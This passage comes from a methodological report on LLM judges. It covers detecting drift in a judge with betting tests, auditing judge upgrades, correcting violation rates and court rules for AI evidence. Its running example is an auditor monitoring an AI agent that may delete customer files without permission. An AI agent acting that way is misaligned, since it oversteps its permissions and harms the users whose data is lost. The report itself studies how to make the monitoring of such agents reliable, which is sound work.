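| Yes | Yes, before the live alarm or within the guard window | The judge changed, and the live alarm is unreliable |

In the last case the product may also have got worse. Li's rule doesn't test for this, because a judge that has changed can't provide trustworthy evidence about the product until someone recalibrates the judge.

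With a yes/no judge like the auditor's, extra false alarms and extra missed violations can cancel out in the average gap. The auditor should therefore run one test on the anchors that contain violations, to track sensitivity, and another on the harmless ones, to track specificity.

### Why repeated significance tests raise false alarms

The risk of a false alarm adds up when the latest scores are compared with the baseline after each new anchor and any difference significant at the 5% level raises an alarm. Repeated checks of a confidence interval accumulate error in the same way. Over 20 independent tests of an unchanged judge, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Successive tests on a moving window share most of their data, so the risk grows more slowly, but it keeps growing for as long as monitoring continues.

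Li tested this practice, a rolling z-test, on simulated streams of 1,200 items in which the judge never changed. Each stream included 240 anchor scores. The test raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams built from one dataset and 67% of those built from another. An on-call team that got this many false alarms would probably start to ignore them.

Testing less often or using a stricter significance level would help, but the evaluator would have to decide in advance how long to monitor, which a betting test doesn't require.

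### How a betting test works

The betting test uses the same idea as the audit method, described earlier, that lets people stop labelling at any time. It starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets on each anchor in turn that the gap has moved. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair, so a stake that grows very large is evidence that the judge has changed.

Li first rescales the gap so that it lies between 0 and 1:

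g = (judge's score − human label + 1) / 2.

Both scores run from 0 to 1, so g is 0.5 when they agree, and higher when the judge is more lenient than the human. To test for a rise above the baseline g₀, the evaluator multiplies the stake after each anchor by

1 + λ · (g − g₀),

where λ is the size of the bet. A second stake tests for a fall, with the sign reversed.

Suppose the baseline is 0.50, the bet is 1.5, and a new version of the judge raises the rescaled gap to 0.60 on every anchor, a large change of 0.20 on the original scale. Each anchor then multiplies the stake by 1 + 1.5 × (0.60 − 0.50), or 1.15.

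| Anchors scored | Stake |
|---|---|
| 10 | 4.0 |
| 20 | 16.4 |
| 26 | 37.9 |
| 27 | 43.5 |

If the alarm threshold is 40, the test raises the alarm at the 27th anchor.

The threshold comes from Ville's inequality, under which fair bets have at most a 1 in 40 chance of ever turning a stake of 1 into 40. With one stake for a rise and one for a fall, the total risk of a false alarm is at most 2 in 40, or 5%. An evaluator who tracks R scores has 2R stakes, so the threshold for a total risk of α is 2R/α. The auditor with a yes/no judge has four stakes, two for each class of anchor, so the threshold for a 5% risk is 80.

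The guarantee holds only if the evaluator chooses each bet before seeing the next score. Li sets λ from the earlier gaps, so the bets grow when those gaps are consistently in the same direction. Because a stake must never fall below zero, λ also has an upper limit, which is 2 when the baseline is 0.50.

Real gaps vary from anchor to anchor, which slows the test. If the rescaled gap alternates between 0.80 and 0.40, the average is still 0.60, but the stake is multiplied by 1.45 and then by 0.85, and it doesn't pass 40 until the 33rd anchor. Small changes take much longer to detect. If the auditor's judge flags 5% of the harmless anchors at the start and 10% after a change, as in this section's opening example, the test would typically need about 210 scores on harmless anchors to reach 80, even with the best possible bet. These scores require paid calls to the judge but no human labels.

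### Two real changes to a judge

Li tested the method on two datasets with human ratings, HelpSteer2 (answers from AI assistants) and TL;DR (summaries). The judge was Gemini 3.1 Pro. In each simulated stream of 1,200 items, something changed after the 300th. Li repeated every condition with 60 different random orders.

One change replaced the judge with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was slightly more lenient on most criteria, by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The other kept the model but gave it a stricter prompt, which lowered most scores on HelpSteer2 by 0.04 to 0.15 and those on TL;DR by 0.10 to 0.23. Half of the 120 runs with the stricter prompt also included a real fall in the product's quality.

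| Result | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| New version: change in the judge detected | 60 of 60 runs | 50 of 60 runs |
| Stricter prompt: alarm correctly attributed to the judge | 110 of 120 runs | 120 of 120 runs |
| No change: false alarms from the betting test | 3% | 3% |
| No change: false alarms from the rolling z-test | 75% | 67% |

The 60 detections come from repeated runs of a single version change. Two of the alarms appear to have come before the change, since a separate comparison in the paper gives the detection rate as 97%. The rolling z-test raised alarms sooner after a change than the betting test did, but 16 of its 60 alarms in the same experiment came before the change.

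Li also tried the Page–Hinkley test, a classical method that accumulates deviations from a baseline. Li first set the test's threshold on separate streams that contained no change. The test raised few false alarms but detected the new version in only 8% of runs on HelpSteer2 and 40% on TL;DR.

The version change was a poor test of whether the method can distinguish a changed judge from a worse product. The live alarm responded only to falling scores, and the new version mostly raised them, so the method was unlikely to report a worse product regardless of what the anchors showed. The stricter prompt provides better evidence because it lowered the live scores, as a worse product would.

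Correct attribution depended on scoring anchors often enough. In an experiment that artificially lowered the judge's scores on HelpSteer2 by 0.25, the method reached the right conclusion in all 60 runs with 200 anchors scored after every fifth item. With 50 anchors scored after every twentieth item, the live alarm usually came long before the anchor alarm, and the method wrongly attributed the fall to the product in 48 of 60 runs. A longer guard window reduces such mistakes, but the team must wait longer before it can conclude that the product is at fault. For the stricter prompt on HelpSteer2, extending the window from 50 items to 300 cut wrong attributions from 29 to 10 out of 120.

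The method detected a worse product less reliably. When only the product had changed, the live test detected the change in 41 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 56 on TL;DR. An evaluator who gets no alarm therefore can't be sure that nothing has changed.

### What a fixed anchor set can miss

Frozen labels can become outdated. If the person responsible for the auditor's rule decides that deleting temporary files no longer counts as a violation, a judge with an updated prompt will disagree with the old labels, and the alarm will sound even though the judge is right. The auditor then has to relabel the affected anchors and measure a new baseline.

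A change limited to one kind of item is also hard to detect. Li's test pools all topics, so if a judge became stricter only on programming answers, the average gap would change very little. Separate tests for each topic would detect this more easily, but they would need more anchors and a higher threshold.

The anchors should stay private, because published ones may be in a newer model's training data. Zhang and Yang asked judges to name the research proposals they were scoring. The newer version of Qwen correctly identified 29%, and the older one 12%. The score difference between versions was larger on proposals a judge recognised. Those proposals were also older and better rated, so the result doesn't show that recognition caused the difference.

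Having people regularly label new items can reveal problems that old anchors can't. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a system in which people label about 300 newly generated explanations a week, with extra weight on recently added titles. If the judge's agreement with them falls outside the range expected from human disagreement, the developers retune its rubric, review the new version by hand before using it, and keep the old one as a backup. During a large online test, the judge stayed within the range every week, so the developers never had to do this. Reading the explanations each week did reveal patterns of failure that didn't show up in the agreement figures.

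This takes far more human work than an anchor set, and the result is harder to interpret. When agreement falls on new items, either the judge or the items have changed. An auditor who can do both should use anchors to check whether the judge has changed and a smaller sample of new transcripts to check whether its calibration still fits the agent's current work.

### Three ways a new version can differ

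Monitoring shows that a judge has changed. The evaluator's next step depends on how the judge has changed, and the average shift in its scores can be misleading. Zhang and Yang distinguish three kinds of failure.

| Failure | What happens to the scores | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | They move up or down together, and the order of the items stays the same | Calibrate: map old scores onto the new scale |
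| Order | Some items change places | Rescore the old items with the new judge, or keep the old judge |
| Resolution | They bunch together, so the judge no longer separates good items from bad | Withhold the new judge |

A recalibration map of the kind used for confidence can fix a change of origin but not a change of order, because it assigns one new score to each old score. If the old judge gave two proposals a 6 and the new judge gives them a 5 and an 8, no map from the old scores can produce both numbers. A map is also little help when nearly every item has the same score, because it can't separate items that share a score.

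Zhang and Yang studied upgrades in three families of open-weight models so they could be sure nothing else about the judge had changed. The judges scored machine-learning research proposals that human reviewers had already assessed. The study used 48 anchors, including 12 sound and 12 flawed proposals, and a pool of 300 others. For Qwen and Gemma, the main comparison used 220 of those 300.

The move from Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 mostly shifted the zero point of the scoring scale. The new version was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation, both on the anchors and in the pool. Given enough examples, a map could correct most of this average difference. But it removed less than 8% of the variation in how far individual proposals' scores had moved, so it was much better at correcting the average than at predicting a particular proposal's new score.

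Gemma 4 differed from Gemma 3 mainly in how it ranked the proposals. Across the pool, it was stricter by an average of only 0.11 standard deviations, which chance could explain. But it was stricter by 0.80 standard deviations on the proposals that reviewers had rated lowest, and more lenient by 0.43 on those they had rated highest. Its scores also matched the reviewers' ratings better than those of any other judge in the study. A new judge can therefore be an improvement even if its scores cannot be compared with the old ones.

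Between versions 3.1 and 3.2, Mistral Small lost its ability to distinguish between most proposals, and version 3.2 gave 93% of the pool the same score. Its average score was higher than version 3.1's, so an evaluator who looked only at the average would have concluded that it had become more lenient. Zhang and Yang report that 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed, but with so many tied scores, which proposals make the top 30% depends heavily on how one breaks the ties. Version 3.1 was also noisy, and 38% of its top 30% changed when it scored the pool a second time.

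The problem was not visible in the written output. Version 3.2 returned scores in the right format, with a different, specific justification for each proposal. When asked only to list defects, it found more in the flawed anchors than in the sound ones, which its predecessor had not done. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning restored part of the spread in its scores, and on code reviews the same version still distinguished good work from bad. The failure therefore depended on the combination of model, prompt and task, so an evaluator has to test a new version on the work it will do.

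Two of the three upgrades also raised the average score, which contradicts the common assumption that newer judges are stricter. A newer version isn't reliably more accurate either. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Zhang and Yang) compared successively larger Qwen3 models and successive MiniMax releases, and found a robust gain in accuracy only between the two smallest Qwen3 models.

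### An audit before the switch

An evaluator who plans to upgrade the judge can check for these failures before the new version scores anything important. Zhang and Yang propose an audit of roughly 200 judge calls in which both versions score the same anchors, which must include items known to be good and items known to be bad. The evaluator then asks three questions in order.

1. Have the scores collapsed? The warning signs are a single score that covers more than half of the items, or a gap between good and bad items of less than 0.30 standard deviations. If either appears, the evaluator withholds the new judge.
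2. Has the order changed? Judges don't rank items identically even when the same version scores them twice, so the evaluator measures that noise first. If the two versions agree with each other less than each agrees with itself, the evaluator rescores old items or keeps the old judge.
3. Has only the origin moved? If the versions disagree about which side of the pass mark an item falls on in more than 10% of cases, the evaluator calibrates.

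Both warning signs in the first question are necessary because when Zhang and Yang drew different samples of anchors for the collapsed Mistral judge, the gap between good and bad items fell below 0.30 only about half the time. The share of items with the same score was a much clearer signal.

The second question is too strict to use alone. In all four pairs that Zhang and Yang compared this way, including Qwen, the two versions agreed with each other less than with themselves, so the rule, applied literally, would never have allowed calibration. An evaluator needs to decide beforehand how much reordering is acceptable for the purpose. Someone who reports an average can accept more than someone who selects the best proposals.

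Zhang and Yang set their thresholds after seeing much of their data, then tested the first and third on two newer pairs of hosted models. On the anchors, GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4, while DeepSeek's V4 Pro was 0.42 more lenient than V4 Flash. The audit found no collapse in either pair and recommended calibration for both.

A check of the GPT pair on 220 more proposals showed that the anchors had revealed the right kind of change but understated its size. The new version was stricter by 0.73 standard deviations on these proposals, and the two versions gave different pass/fail results on 33% of them, compared with 12.5% of the anchors. A calibration map fitted to the anchors reduced the disagreement to 19%. For Gemma, the anchors had overstated the average change. An anchor audit can therefore show which problem to expect, but measuring its size also requires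 scoring a sample of ordinary items.

The auditor's yes/no judge has no scale to shift, but the same audit works with a few changes. The auditor runs both versions on the same labelled transcripts and compares their sensitivity, specificity and Youden's J. If the new version's J is close to zero, the auditor withholds it. If J is acceptable but the error rates have changed, the auditor needs a new calibration before correcting any rates. The auditor should also count the transcripts on which the versions disagree, because two versions with the same error rates can still flag different transcripts, which matters a great deal to the customers whose sessions are flagged even if the reported rate barely changes.

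### What to do with past results

An auditor who finds that a judge has changed needs to work out which earlier results are wrong. Laboratories have a procedure for this in ISO/IEC's *General requirements for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories* (2017), usually called ISO/IEC 17025. The standard counts software as equipment and also covers equipment outside a laboratory's permanent control, a description that fits a hosted judge. It applies to laboratories, but an auditor can follow the same steps.

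IECEx's *Checklist for Testing and Calibration Laboratories* (2018), a draft from a certification body for equipment used in explosive atmospheres, reproduces the standard's requirements clause by clause. A laboratory must take equipment that gives questionable results out of service until it has verified that the equipment works correctly. It must also examine the effect of the fault and carry out "an impact analysis on previous results". Where necessary, it must notify the customer and recall the work. It must also define who may authorise work to resume.

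The auditor should first stop using the judge in new reports and find out when it changed. The alarm comes later than the change because evidence takes time to build up. In Li's experiments on HelpSteer2, the typical delay was 370 live items for the stricter prompt and 498 for the new version. The auditor should treat every verdict since the last reliable check as suspect, then use the stored anchor scores and the run logs to narrow the period. The standard's requirement to record the software version of equipment helps with this.

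A violation rate from that period is still valid if the auditor corrected it with labels from a random sample of the same transcripts, even if the judge changed halfway through. The labels show how often the verdicts actually used were wrong, whichever version of the judge produced them. The auditor can't rely on a rate that used an older calibration. The auditor also can't rely on individual flags accepted without reading the transcript, because the limit on their error rate applied to the old judge.

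If the old version is still available, the auditor can run it again on the stored transcripts. Otherwise people have to label some of them. In the example at the start of this section, the judge flagged 19% of the month's transcripts, and the old calibration gave a violation rate of 19%. Suppose raters check random samples of that month's flagged and unflagged transcripts, and find violations in 55% of the flagged ones and 3.5% of the others. The corrected rate is then

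0.19 × 0.55 + 0.81 × 0.035 = 13.3%,

so the agent hasn't got worse, and any report that said it had needs correcting. Under ISO/IEC 17025, a laboratory can't quietly replace the number. It has to issue an identified amendment or a new report that refers to the original, make clear what has changed and, where appropriate, give the reason.

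## Deciding what a judgment without a calibration may support

Many researchers use model labels without a calibration. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how often such labels lead to wrong conclusions. The study collected 37 labelling tasks from published social science, such as deciding whether a sentence in a British party manifesto takes a left-wing or right-wing economic position. Eighteen models produced 13 million labels for these tasks.

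The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses, once with the human labels and once with each set of model labels. A hypothesis might be that Conservative manifestos contain a larger share of right-wing sentences than Labour ones. They treated the results from the human labels as correct, so model labels could lead to an error by producing a significant difference that wasn't in the human labels (a false discovery), missing one that was, or reversing its direction.

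| Source of the labels | False discoveries | Missed differences | Reversed differences | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 30% | 34% | 6% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| GPT-4o mini | 29% | 32% | 5% | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The overall risk gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a difference in the human labels.

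Random labels produced far fewer false discoveries than GPT-4o's did. Random errors affect both groups in a comparison alike, so they mostly hide real differences, but a model's errors can fall more heavily on one group and create a difference where none exists. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) therefore describes choosing a labelling model as implicitly choosing an error profile.

Suppose 10% of the texts in each of two groups are hostile, and a model catches 80% of them in both. If it wrongly flags 5% of the harmless texts in one group and 10% in the other, it flags 12.5% of the first group and 17% of the second. With 1,000 texts per group, that difference is statistically significant (p < 0.01), although the groups are equally hostile.

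High accuracy wasn't a reliable safeguard. On one task, Baumann and colleagues found an overall risk of 50% even though the labels had an F1 score of 0.93. A researcher who wants a particular result can also search for it by trying different models and prompts. For 94% of the hypotheses with no difference in the human labels, at least one tested combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference.

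The researchers also compared ways of using a small number of human labels. Mixing them with uncorrected model labels still led to false discoveries in at least 30% of cases. With 100 human labels alone, the rate was about 10%. Confidence-driven inference, which has people label more of the items the model probably got wrong and then adjusts for that selection, reached the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels. Design-based supervised learning (DSL), described earlier, also lowered the rate substantially. But these corrections missed real differences up to 60 percentage points more often than the uncorrected mixture. On average, using 1,000 human labels alone had the lowest overall risk, at about 20%.

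The models are now old, and current ones may do better. Part of the measured risk also comes from the comparison itself, since changing a few labels can flip a result near the significance threshold. Error rates were highest near the threshold, but they remained high for hypotheses far from it, which a few changed labels wouldn't explain.

### Four ways a calibration can be missing

| What is missing | Example | What the auditor knows about the judge's errors |
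|---|---|---|
| Any comparison with reference labels | The judge read 2,000 transcripts and people read none | Nothing |
| Enough labels | People labelled 30 transcripts | A very wide range |
| Labels for this judge and this kind of work | The labels come from an older version of the judge or from another agent | Error rates that may no longer apply |
| Human or verified labels | A stronger model checked the verdicts | How often two models agree |

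A calibration with too few labels can look convincing. Suppose the judge caught 8 of 10 labelled violations and wrongly flagged 1 of 20 harmless transcripts. Its measured sensitivity is 80% and its specificity 95%. Correcting the 15% flag rate with those figures gives an estimated violation rate of 13.3%, the same as with 300 labels. But the 95% intervals run from 44% to 97% for sensitivity and from 75% to almost 100% for specificity. Within those intervals, the true violation rate could be anywhere from 0 to 34%.

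Passing a weak test isn't enough to justify reusing labels from another version or another kind of work. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* warns against presenting a judge as approved just because the paper's one-sided test didn't reject it.

If only another model has checked the judge, the auditor should report the result as disagreement, not error. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026), a study of answers about Indian financial regulation, uses a language model to check a strict scoring rule. It reports how often the model rejected answers that the rule accepted, and avoids the terms "false positive" and "false negative" because they would imply that the model was right.

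Treating a model's labels as the truth can cause large errors when positives are rare. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) considers a diagnostic model with a sensitivity and specificity of 95%, for a disease that 10% of patients have. If a language model with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% supplies the reference labels, a third of the patients it labels as ill are healthy, and the diagnostic model's measured sensitivity is about 65% on average. The paper reports errors of up to 37 points.

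A flawed reference can still be useful if its error rates are known. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) derives the range of sensitivities and specificities that a test could have, given an imperfect reference, and uses these to calculate a range for how common the disease is. An auditor could do the same for an AI judge, using a stronger model as the reference, but only after measuring the stronger model's errors against human labels.

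### What the flags can show without labels

If the judge's errors could be of any size, the 300 flags are compatible with every violation rate from 0 to 100%. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove this by constructing a judge that flags violations and harmless transcripts at the same rate. If that rate is 15%, the judge flags 15% of any collection, whatever the true violation rate. Assuming that the judge is at least as likely to flag a violation as a harmless transcript doesn't narrow this range, because the constructed judge meets that assumption. They also prove that any method whose 95% intervals are valid for every possible judge must return the whole range from 0 to 100% at least 90% of the time.

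The auditor can get a narrower range by assuming limits on the error rates. Suppose the judge's sensitivity lies between 60% and 95% and its specificity between 85% and 99%. The lowest possible violation rate is 0, because at a specificity of 85% all 300 flags could be false alarms. The highest possible rate combines the highest specificity, which makes nearly all flags correct, with the lowest sensitivity, which means the judge missed the most violations:

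θ = (0.15 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.14 / 0.59 = 23.7%.

The 15% flag rate is therefore compatible with a true rate from 0 to about 24%. The table shows how other assumptions change the range.

| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | Possible violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anything | Anything | 0–100% |
| At least 60% | At least 85% | 0–25% |
| 60–95% | 85–99% | 0–24% |
| 60–95% | 93–99% | 9–24% |
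| 75–95% | 93–99% | 9–19% |

The minimum specificity largely determines the lower end of the range, so an auditor who wants to show that the agent broke any rules should look for evidence that the judge rarely flags harmless transcripts. The maximum values matter much less, since removing them only raises the upper end from 24% to 25%.

These limits can't come from the judge's verdicts. For a similar bound, Ameur and colleagues accept limits from external human calibration, from tests on deliberately altered cases, or from a range the evaluator registered in advance. An auditor who chose the limits after seeing the flag rate could pick ones that make the agent look safe.

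Even a wide range can rule out some claims, such as the claim in this example that the agent breaks the rules in a third of its runs. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) used the same approach early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when the accuracy of the tests was uncertain and the people who took them weren't typical of the population. Its bounds on the share of infected people who died excluded the "flu-like" values that people were speculating about at the time. According to the paper, stronger assumptions would have tightened the bounds but made them less credible.

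An auditor can estimate a minimum violation rate by labeling only flagged transcripts. Suppose the auditor reads 50 random flags and finds 35 violations. With 95% confidence, at least 57% of all the flags are correct, so at least 8.5% of the 2,000 transcripts contain a violation. This estimate requires no assumption about the judge's sensitivity, but it doesn't show how many violations the judge missed.

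Adding more judges doesn't remove the need for outside evidence. If three judges made their mistakes independently, an evaluator could work out their error rates from how often they agree. But models often make the same mistakes. In an example from Ameur and colleagues, assuming independence gave a success rate of 50.2% when the true rate was 52.5%, and allowing for shared mistakes gave a range from 41% to 60%. In their simulations, the average error of the label-free method rose from 0.9 to 3.4 points as shared mistakes became more common, while a random human audit of 10% of the runs kept it below 1 point.

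When an outside source provides limits on each judge's errors, the evaluator should keep the judges' verdicts separate instead of counting votes. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer did this with three models that labelled toxic comments and got a range about half as wide as the one from the vote count.

### Getting labels before making the claim

A small random sample can be better than a set of plausible assumptions. If raters find 13 violations in 100 random transcripts, the 95% interval runs from about 8% to 21%, which is narrower than 0 to 24% and doesn't depend on the judge. Ameur and colleagues recommend a random human audit as the default whenever the budget allows, with a panel of judges only as an additional check.

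Sometimes labels aren't available in time, perhaps because the transcripts are confidential or only a few specialists understand them. Srivastava and Sah advise organizations to set the required confidence before looking at the evidence, based on how much is at stake and which mistake would be worse. If the evidence doesn't provide that confidence, an organization can gather more, postpone the decision or add controls that limit the damage. A company that doesn't yet know how often its agent deletes files without permission could require a person to approve every deletion until the labels arrive.

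### Comparing systems without known error rates

Another option is to drop the absolute figure and use the judge's scores only to compare systems. *Agentic Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Auditable Commercial Registry Analysis* (Capozzi and Helbing, 2026) does this for a system that answers questions about companies from Switzerland's official gazette. GPT-5 scored the answers of seven versions and baselines from 0 to 1. A human check of 40 scores found a correlation of 0.72 and a weighted kappa of 0.70 between the human and GPT-5 scores. The researchers treated the scores as "comparative indicators rather than absolute ground-truth labels".

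The case for this is that errors affecting every system equally don't change their order. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of medical reasoning about patient records, goes further and concludes that a difference in score reflects the systems and not the grader, since the judge, prompt and rubric are fixed within each metric. That doesn't follow, because a fixed judge can still make different errors on different systems. On the MMLU-Pro biology questions described earlier, the same judge with the same prompt made different errors on two models and reversed their order. CliniCARE-Bench's judge, GPT-5.5, is also one of the systems being evaluated, a dependency the paper examines separately.

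A comparison without calibration is safer when the gap is large. Capozzi and Helbing's full system had an average correctness score of 0.83, against 0.26 for the best baseline that searched the documents without the graph of companies and people. The judge's errors would have to differ greatly between the two systems to create that gap. On the biology questions, judge errors distorted the comparison by 16 to 18 points. One version's 5-point lead over another could therefore come entirely from the judge's errors, and 40 checked answers are too few to rule that out.

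If the auditor has only a range for each agent's true rate, they can rank one agent above another only if the two ranges don't overlap. Ranking agents by midpoints is unsafe because the true rate can be anywhere in the range. In 1,000 simulations by Ameur and colleagues, ranking by midpoints never gave the correct full order, while the ranks based on non-overlapping ranges were always compatible with the true ones.

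The restriction also has to appear wherever the figures do. Capozzi and Helbing report 0.26 and 0.83 in their abstract without mentioning that the scores are only comparative, so a reader could mistake 0.83 for the share of correct answers. Sarkar is more explicit, calling the judge of financial promotions "a strong baseline, not a deployable assessor". *Auditing the Judge* likewise says that anyone who needs probabilities instead of a ranking would have to add a calibration stage and validate it separately.

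### Leaving a judgment out, or using it to start an inquiry

The strictest option is to exclude the judgment, which makes sense when it would be the only support for a serious claim and nobody can check it. *DEMM-Bench* (2026) tests whether the records of an AI agent's actions are sufficient to answer questions about its governance. Its standard baselines don't need a language model. Researchers may add one, but they must then report the model family, the prompt version, how much repeated verdicts varied, and how often the model gave unusable answers, disagreed or abstained. These rules are meant to prevent any single model from becoming the authority on the labels.

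Auditors should decide whether to exclude uncalibrated judgments before anyone sees the verdicts. Otherwise an auditor could keep favourable judgments and drop unfavourable ones as "unvalidated". For the same reason, Baumann and colleagues recommend registering models and prompts in advance and reporting every combination tested.

Excluding uncalibrated judgments can also discard useful warnings. In the earlier example, only about one flag in seven was correct, but someone reading flagged transcripts would still find violations nearly three times as often as someone reading random ones. If a judge flags a transcript because an agent may have deleted a customer's files, ignoring the flag because nobody has calibrated the judge would be hard to defend.

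But a flag can prompt someone to read a transcript without being treated as proof of what the transcript shows. Once a person has read it and found the deletion, the transcript is the evidence, and the judge's error rates no longer affect that case. This answers the objection well as long as people read the flagged transcripts before acting. If the judge flags more transcripts than they can read, a company may start suspending accounts or blaming users based on the flags alone. Courts and regulators have their own rules about such decisions.

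Reading only flagged transcripts doesn't justify general claims either. An unflagged transcript may still be harmful. If the judge flags some customers' sessions more readily than others', reviewers will find more violations among those customers even if violations are equally common among all customers. The auditor can reduce both problems by having reviewers also read randomly chosen unflagged transcripts.

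An organization can sometimes act on verdicts without reading each item if it knows that the judge's errors are mostly harmless. In *Synthetic Contrastive Reasoning for Multi-Table Q&A*, Singh, Su and Howard (2026) used Gemini 2.0 Flash to filter generated reasoning examples for training another model, discarding those whose final answer didn't match the known one. A comparison with human labels showed that the judge rejected more correct examples than it accepted wrong ones, so the filter lost some usable training data but kept most errors out. The researchers knew this only because people had checked the judge. They used the same method to score their finished models, where wrongly rejecting correct answers would make the reported accuracy too low.

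### Rules for gates and records

Some software tools now enforce parts of these practices. Attest, a tool for testing AI agents, stores each calibration under a key made up of the rubric's name, the rubric's version and a fingerprint of the prompt, according to its guide *Judge Calibration*. A new rubric version invalidates the old figures by design. The key doesn't include the judge's model, so changing the model wouldn't invalidate them in the same way. The guide tells users to recalibrate after a model upgrade, but they have to remember to do it. The guide also describes calibration as a debugging tool and "not a daily gate".

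eval-harness, another testing tool, does use calibration as a gate. Its calibration command compares the judge's pass/fail verdicts with human ones and makes the software build fail if they agree on less than a set share of cases, 80% by default. The build also fails if the judge is the same model as the one under test, a rule that *CliniCARE-Bench* would break. The tool prints a confusion matrix, and it warns users if the judge's scores rise too closely with the length of the answers.

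The gate prevents a team from using a judge that nobody has checked, but passing it is weak evidence that the judge is accurate. A judge that was right on 17 of 20 cases would pass, although the 95% interval for its agreement runs from 62% to 97%. A judge that never flagged anything would also pass if violations were rare among the cases. The documentation recommends roughly equal numbers of passes and failures, which would stop such a judge from passing but wouldn't make the estimate from a small set more precise.

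A gate also can't detect when the figures it receives don't measure the judge. Chang and Zhu (2026), in *Four Ledgers, Not One Score*, examined a private system that turned invented Japanese care reports into structured notes. Its developers had planted 69 errors in 47 notes. Reviewers finished 22 of the notes, confirming 22 planted errors, rejecting 9 and adding 79 errors they had found themselves. The software stored the planted errors under a name meant for the judge's findings, and its scoring code would have turned these counts into a precision of 0.71 and a recall of 0.22. But the records contained no independent output from a judge, so any judge would have received the same scores.

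Chang and Zhu therefore require four separate records: the errors somebody planted, the errors the judge reported, the reviewers' decisions on each reported item, and the errors the reviewers found themselves. They allow researchers to report a judge's precision or recall only if all of these conditions hold:

- The judge's output exists as a separate record from a fixed version.
- The judge couldn't see the list of planted errors.
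- Reviewers decided on every finding that counts towards the score.
- Reviewers searched for missed errors by a documented procedure.
- The items are fixed and separate from those used to tune the prompt.
- A fixed rule determines which finding matches which error.

If any condition fails, the result should be reported as "not identifiable", not as zero or one. The software in the case study instead returned a perfect score of 1.0 when the denominator was zero. Missing reviews also shouldn't be counted as confirmations or rejections. Reviewers had made no decision on 38 of the 69 planted errors, so the share they would confirm lies between 32%, if they rejected all 38, and 87%, if they confirmed them all. This single case shows that such a failure can happen, but not how often.

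*OmniStepBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents, changes a suspicious positive score to zero if a second model finds no support for it. Fixed rules pick out the suspicious scores, such as credit for an empty output, and the second model comes from another family. Zero is reasonable for an empty output, but in less clear cases it records the second model's opinion as a certain failure by the agent. The procedure also can't correct a judge that was too harsh, because it can only lower scores.

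If the judge had returned no readable verdict on 40 of the 2,000 transcripts, the auditor could report the flagged share as between 15% and 17%. Counting the 40 as harmless would hide that uncertainty. If nobody has calibrated the judge, the auditor should record the calibration basis as "reference: none", so that a later reader doesn't assume someone checked the judge.

### How common these rules are

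We don't know how many teams follow such rules. The documentation of Attest and eval-harness shows that the rules exist, but not how often people use them. The closest figures come from Baumann and colleagues, who reviewed 93 papers from 2022 to 2025 that tested models as labellers for social science or gave advice on using them. Of these, 85 recommended using models, at least under certain conditions, and 48 of the 85 disregarded validation. Only four papers mentioned the risk of false conclusions in later statistical analyses. The review covers papers that evaluate or recommend labelling with models, so it doesn't show what researchers do in ordinary studies.

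*The Hidden Methodological Layer* (2026) classified threats to validity in software engineering research that uses language models. It recorded only three instances of model errors carrying over into later results. It is more likely that researchers seldom look for or report such errors than that the errors are rare, given how often Baumann and colleagues found wrong conclusions.

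## How courts, regulators, auditors and AI developers check model judgments

If one of the auditor's findings leads to a lawsuit, a court rather than the auditor decides whether a jury will hear about the 300 flags, and the other side can challenge them. Similarly, drug companies that use AI to measure whether a treatment works need medicines regulators to accept the measurement.

### AI output in US courts

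Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires US federal courts to test the reliability of expert testimony. The party that calls an expert must show that the testimony rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. An expert who relies on an AI tool has to justify relying on it. If a statistician testified about the auditor's violation rate, the other side could therefore question the calibration set, the raters and the sampling weights.

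Courts have more difficulty checking a model's judgment when no expert testifies. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin points out, in an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem*, 2026), that no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the perpetrator. Questioning the officer won't reveal how often ChatGPT is wrong, because the officer doesn't know.

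Judge Jesse Furman chairs the committee that drafts changes to the federal evidence rules. His *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) illustrates the same gap with facial recognition results presented by someone who merely "pressed the button". A separate rule on authenticity addresses whether a system "produces an accurate result", but its threshold is significantly lower than the one for expert testimony.

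Bellin and the committee disagree about whether the rule against hearsay can fill the gap. Hearsay is, roughly, a statement made outside court and offered as proof of what it asserts. Bellin looks to the hearsay rule for an answer, as his title, *Evidence Law's AI Problem and the Hearsay Solution*, indicates. The committee thinks the rule probably doesn't apply, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI system. That fact could instead support applying the rule, since courts distrust hearsay largely because nobody can cross-examine the person who made the statement.

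### What the draft Rule 707 would require

The committee's own proposal is a new Rule 707, which would apply when a party offers AI output without an expert and that output would count as expert testimony if it came from a person. Under the committee's May 2026 revision, the party would have to show that the evidence will help the court, rests on sufficient facts or data, and comes from reliable principles and methods reliably applied to the case. The party would also have to give the other side reasonable notice.

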